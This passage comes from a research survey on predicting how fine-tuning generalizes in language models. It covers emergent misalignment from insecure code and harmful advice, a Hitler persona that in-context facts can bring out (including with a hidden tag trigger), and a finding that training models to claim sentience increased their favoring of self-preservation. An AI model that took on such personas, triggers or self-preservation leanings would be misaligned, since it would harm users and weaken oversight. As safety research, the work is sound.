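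dμ = χ d*h*, and so d*h* = χ<sup>+</sup> dμ.

The second equation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the model. Here χ<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of χ, which is used in place of an inverse when χ is not a square matrix.

The medical demonstrations fit several behaviors equally well, and one experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. The researchers trained small transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses were correct. Every training example fit two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. Strings such as "))((" distinguish between the rules because they have equal numbers of each parenthesis but aren't properly nested. Models trained on the original data classified such strings correctly 31% of the time on average.

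Wang and Murfet then added strings properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so they don't directly favor either rule. But the measurements suggested that adding them would make the nesting rule harder to learn, and all 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses had the opposite effect and raised average accuracy to 50%.

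The second result went in the predicted direction, but for a different reason. The researchers expected the added strings to make the counting rule harder, but the strings mainly made the nesting rule easier. The equations hold only for very small changes in the data, which may explain the difference. The method also needed measurements from 30 trained models, some following each rule, so it wasn't a forecast from an untuned model. Wang and Murfet also showed that reweighting text could speed up or nearly prevent the formation of a known mechanism in a language model with only 3 million parameters.

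### Direction, size and naming the behavior

The methods differ in what a developer must specify in advance and in what they predict.

| Method | What to name in advance | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average activation | The behavior, with questions that test for it | Predicts only increases | Poor |
| Comparing features in preferred and rejected responses | Nothing | Yes, mainly on prompts like those in the data | Relative size, in domain |
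| Ranking values | A list of values, with example responses | Relative to other values | No |
| Transferability score | The subject, with sample questions | No | Relative size |

No method in the table gives an out-of-domain elicitation rate that a developer could rely on. The average-activation method predicts a rate, but its errors were as large as 80 points. The feature comparison and the transferability score only rank changes by size. To convert those rankings into rates, a developer would need results from earlier fine-tuning runs, which the text-based forecaster and the probit line also require.

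Comparing preferred and rejected responses is the most useful method when a developer doesn't know what to look for, but a set of demonstrations has no rejected responses. A developer can instead compare each demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt, as the values experiments did for supervised fine-tuning. This also accounts for what the model would have written anyway.

For the dangerous medical answers, a developer could make this comparison using features already linked to misbehavior, such as OpenAI's toxic-persona feature. If the demonstrations activated that feature much more than the model's own answers did, the developer would have reason to test for unsafe advice on other topics. But these studies didn't test whether such a difference predicts how often the tuned model gives unsafe advice about home repairs.

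## Forecasting from examples in the prompt and the model's own predictions

The easiest way to forecast generalization is to put some of the demonstrations in the untuned model's prompt, add a question on an unrelated topic, and sample several answers. The share of those answers that show the behavior is the forecast of the fine-tuned model's elicitation rate. For the dangerous medical answers, the prompt would contain a few of the medical questions with their dangerous answers, followed by a question about home repairs.

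This requires no training or access to the weights, so it also works on proprietary models. A prompt can hold a whole ten-example dataset, but 2,048 examples of 200 tokens each would take about 410,000 tokens. For larger datasets, the developer usually has to pick a sample.

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a forecast of training based on it can be right only if the same examples change behavior similarly when the model sees them in its prompt and when it trains on them.

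### Examples as evidence

One reason to expect this comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it were estimating whether the speaker it is imitating has a certain persona. "Belief" here means only a probability inferred from the model's outputs. Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the persona, while steering changes how likely the persona was to begin with:

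log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>

*p* is the probability of a response that fits the persona, *b* is the starting log-odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *N* is the number of examples. The constant *a* sets the effect of steering, γ sets the weight of the examples, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, with no steering. The probability of the persona is about 2% after four examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The persona seems absent for a while and then takes over quickly. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

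Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers for five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. But they fitted each persona separately, and the examples and test questions were of the same kind, so the result provides little evidence about generalization to other topics.

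The experiment also involved no fine-tuning. The account could plausibly extend to fine-tuning, because Wang, Engels and colleagues found that training sometimes acts like adding a constant vector to the activations. Fine-tuning might therefore raise *b*, as steering does.

Berczi and colleagues found some support for this in their GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on facts about Hitler. They put contradictory examples in the prompt, such as an answer that an AI has no physical form and so does not wear glasses. These examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two training passes through the data but only 14% after five, as one would expect if longer training had raised the starting log-odds further.

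But four or eight contradictory examples sometimes made the persona more likely. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format itself resembled the training data. A count of examples for and against a persona would not account for this.

### Historical personas

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether examples in the prompt could produce the Hitler persona without fine-tuning. They gave the models up to 32 of the harmless biographical facts and asked questions about identity and unrelated subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of identity answers that matched Hitler rose steeply at around six facts and reached about 100% by 15. In GPT-4.1, it leveled off at about 90%.

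Answers to other questions also changed, and Llama's average alignment score on a broad set of 38 questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The prompt could also reproduce a hidden trigger. When the biographical facts carried special tags and an equal number of ordinary AI answers did not, Llama took on the persona mainly in response to tagged questions.

However, the method failed to predict the broad effects of fine-tuning on three datasets. Up to 90 examples of old bird names, German city names or Israeli dishes in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona.

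The researchers suggest that examples in a prompt work only when they point to a coherent persona that is well represented in pretraining. This can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on bird names did bring out a nineteenth-century persona, so the model must have had something like it. Each bird name may be only weak evidence for that persona, and fine-tuning presented 624 examples, counting repeats, compared with at most 90 in the prompt.

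A general problem with the method is that no rule converts a number of examples in the prompt into a number of training passes or a learning rate. For GPT-4.1, the 90% rate with examples in the prompt falls between the rates after two and five passes of fine-tuning.

The model may also detect what the user is doing. When a reader tried a similar prompt on Llama, its replies included comments that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues had seen such replies too, and agreed that prompted personas are largely role-play.

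Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the difference in the activations. They trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then tested claims that a historical figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. Prompting, in-context examples and simple fine-tuning on a figure's answers all changed what the model said but did little to change how it represented these claims. In Llama 3.3 70B, simple fine-tuning raised the claims' score by only 0.05. Training on bad medical advice produced a rise of 0.28 in the score of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

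When challenged, the model fine-tuned on a historical figure defended its false claims 14% of the time, compared with 56% for the misaligned model. The gap is large, although the two models were tested on different claims. A prompt may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for simple persona training but a poorer one for emergent misalignment, especially over a long conversation.

### Emergent misalignment from a prompt

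Findings differ on whether examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment. In the original insecure-code study, fine-tuning caused it but examples in the prompt did not. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the examples.

In one experiment, models received eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The same harmful text appeared either as the assistant's earlier responses or as excerpts from documents. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was higher with earlier responses than with document excerpts, by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. The excerpts alone caused almost no misaligned answers.

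Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, about 11 points for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. But fine-tuning on these same datasets readily makes Qwen models misaligned, so for such models a forecast from examples in the prompt would be falsely reassuring.

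Gemini's misalignment on the finance data was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. In the belief-update formula, by contrast, additional examples can only make the persona more likely. The formula has no term for a model detecting a harmful pattern and refusing to continue it.

A prompt that does make a model harmful may affect different questions than fine-tuning would. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model from before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question's activations lay from the average for the insecure-code prompts. After fine-tuning, more distant questions tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.75 across four models. With eight harmful exchanges in the prompt instead, more distant questions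 tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of +0.43.

This is weaker evidence against the prompt method than it appears. The eight exchanges were harmful answers to the standard misalignment questions and contained no insecure code, so there was little reason to expect their effect to depend on distance from the code dataset.

### A comparison across 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time, such as cooperation, risk-taking or claiming to be sentient. After each run, they measured how much 23 other traits changed, which they call spillover. Some of it was unwelcome. For example, training models to claim sentience made them favor their own preservation more strongly.

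The table shows how well several forecasts ranked these changes. Not every row covers all three models.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Other models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations | 0.71 |
| Eight demonstrations in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.67 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The same model's average change when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
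| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| Eight demonstrations in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B assistant | 0.16 |

Forecasting from examples in the prompt worked well for the base model but badly for the assistant made from it. A likely reason is that fine-tuning the assistant on almost any trait moved it back toward its base model. For example, it refused fewer harmful requests whatever the demonstrations were about. Examples in a prompt may not undo earlier training in this way, and the base model has no such training to undo. This is a problem for the method because the models developers fine-tune are often finished assistants.

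Prompting and fine-tuning were more alike in the overall amount of spillover. With each method, the average change in the other traits was typically 20% to 31% as large as the change in the demonstrated trait. So prompting may roughly predict how much will spread even when it doesn't correctly predict which traits will change. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and tried only eight examples, so their results don't show whether a longer prompt would have helped the assistant.

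Describing a trait may work better than demonstrating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. In one dataset, every reaction came from someone who believed they were incapable. Models trained on it answered "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though both could answer the questions.

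When the researchers put the belief in the prompt instead, the behavioral effects appeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both failures were in Qwen3-8B, on tasks linked to feeling incapable. But every prompt with examples also described the persona, which a developer can't do without yet knowing which persona a dataset will bring out. The comparison also used whichever prompt had the largest effect.

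### Training a model to predict its own answers

A developer could ask a model to predict how training would change it. The table shows that the models in Hunter and colleagues' study did this less accurately than Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the behavior of other models. They got the direction of change right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. Chen and colleagues found that self-forecasts also failed on AlignmentForecastBench.

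A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, led by Tianyi Qiu, tried to train this ability. It started from the prompt method and corrected its errors with the results of real fine-tuning runs:

1. Take two small datasets, such as career advice and finance advice.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the career examples and ask it the finance questions. It might now recommend putting everything into the stock market.
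3. Give the original model a few career examples in its prompt, followed by the same finance question. Left alone, it might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. Train it to produce the fine-tuned copy's answer instead, and repeat with other pairs of datasets.

The researchers built 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice on different topics. They used 50 to train the predictor, which gave 2,500 pairs of examples and questions, and held out the other 50. In the test pairs, the examples, the questions or both came from held-out datasets. A judge rated how harmful the predicted and real answers were from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the two ratings.

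One baseline was the untrained model with the same prompt. Two others used real answers from fine-tuned models but shuffled them. One of these replaced the right model's answers with those of models fine-tuned on other datasets.

The trained predictor beat every baseline on all three kinds of test pair with Qwen3-4B-Base, but did worse than the shuffled answers with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base. The failure is not very informative, because the choice of training dataset made almost no difference to the smaller model's answers, so there was little for a predictor to learn.

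The successful case was also easy, because anyone who has seen bad career advice lead to bad finance advice can guess that bad education advice will do the same. The researchers therefore built a second set from trivial habits and preferences, and a 14-billion-parameter model predicted well on that set too. But these effects were also easy to guess. For example, a model trained to want a job as an artist tended to say it handled stress with creative activities.

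The closest they came to testing a surprising case was with the small model trained on old German city names. That model gave Poland as the main victim of aggression and "German" as the aggressor. The predictor, trained on unrelated datasets, answered Belgium and Montenegro. Both answers were wrong, though this is only one example.

### What a convincing test would need

The researchers lacked a large set of surprising effects that small models reproduce. Ye and colleagues' datasets could now provide much of such a set, since many of them produce side effects that recur across several small models. A fair test would mix them with similar datasets that have no side effect, so that a predictor could not score well by always predicting something strange. It would also hold out whole kinds of side effect, because testing on fifty new topics of bad advice would show little more than whether the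 predictor has learned that training on bad advice has broader effects.

Narrow transfer is a known weakness of related training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. It notes that any generalization reported in earlier work of this kind was only to closely related settings, such as another dataset or another way of planting a hint.

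Each test dataset would need several fine-tuning runs. The experiment with US presidents succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, so a predictor that gives one definite answer could be right or wrong by luck. It should instead predict the share of runs and responses that show the behavior. The developer should also fix the number and format of the examples beforehand, since the results with Gemini show that format can matter a lot.

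A model could make good forecasts without knowing anything special about itself. It might have learned how language models in general respond to training, and another model trained on the same results might do just as well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) illustrates this problem with predictions of present behavior. On one test, models' descriptions of themselves became more accurate after training, but so did a prediction based only on the average behavior of other models, because the training had made the models more typical. A test of self-prediction therefore needs an outside predictor trained on the same data. It also has to measure the behavior of the model the forecast is about, because training the predictor changes its own weights.

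The OLMo checkpoints offer a way to separate the two explanations because they reacted in opposite ways to the same insecure code. If predictors built from different checkpoints made different forecasts and each was correct, they would be using information about their own weights that is not in the training examples.
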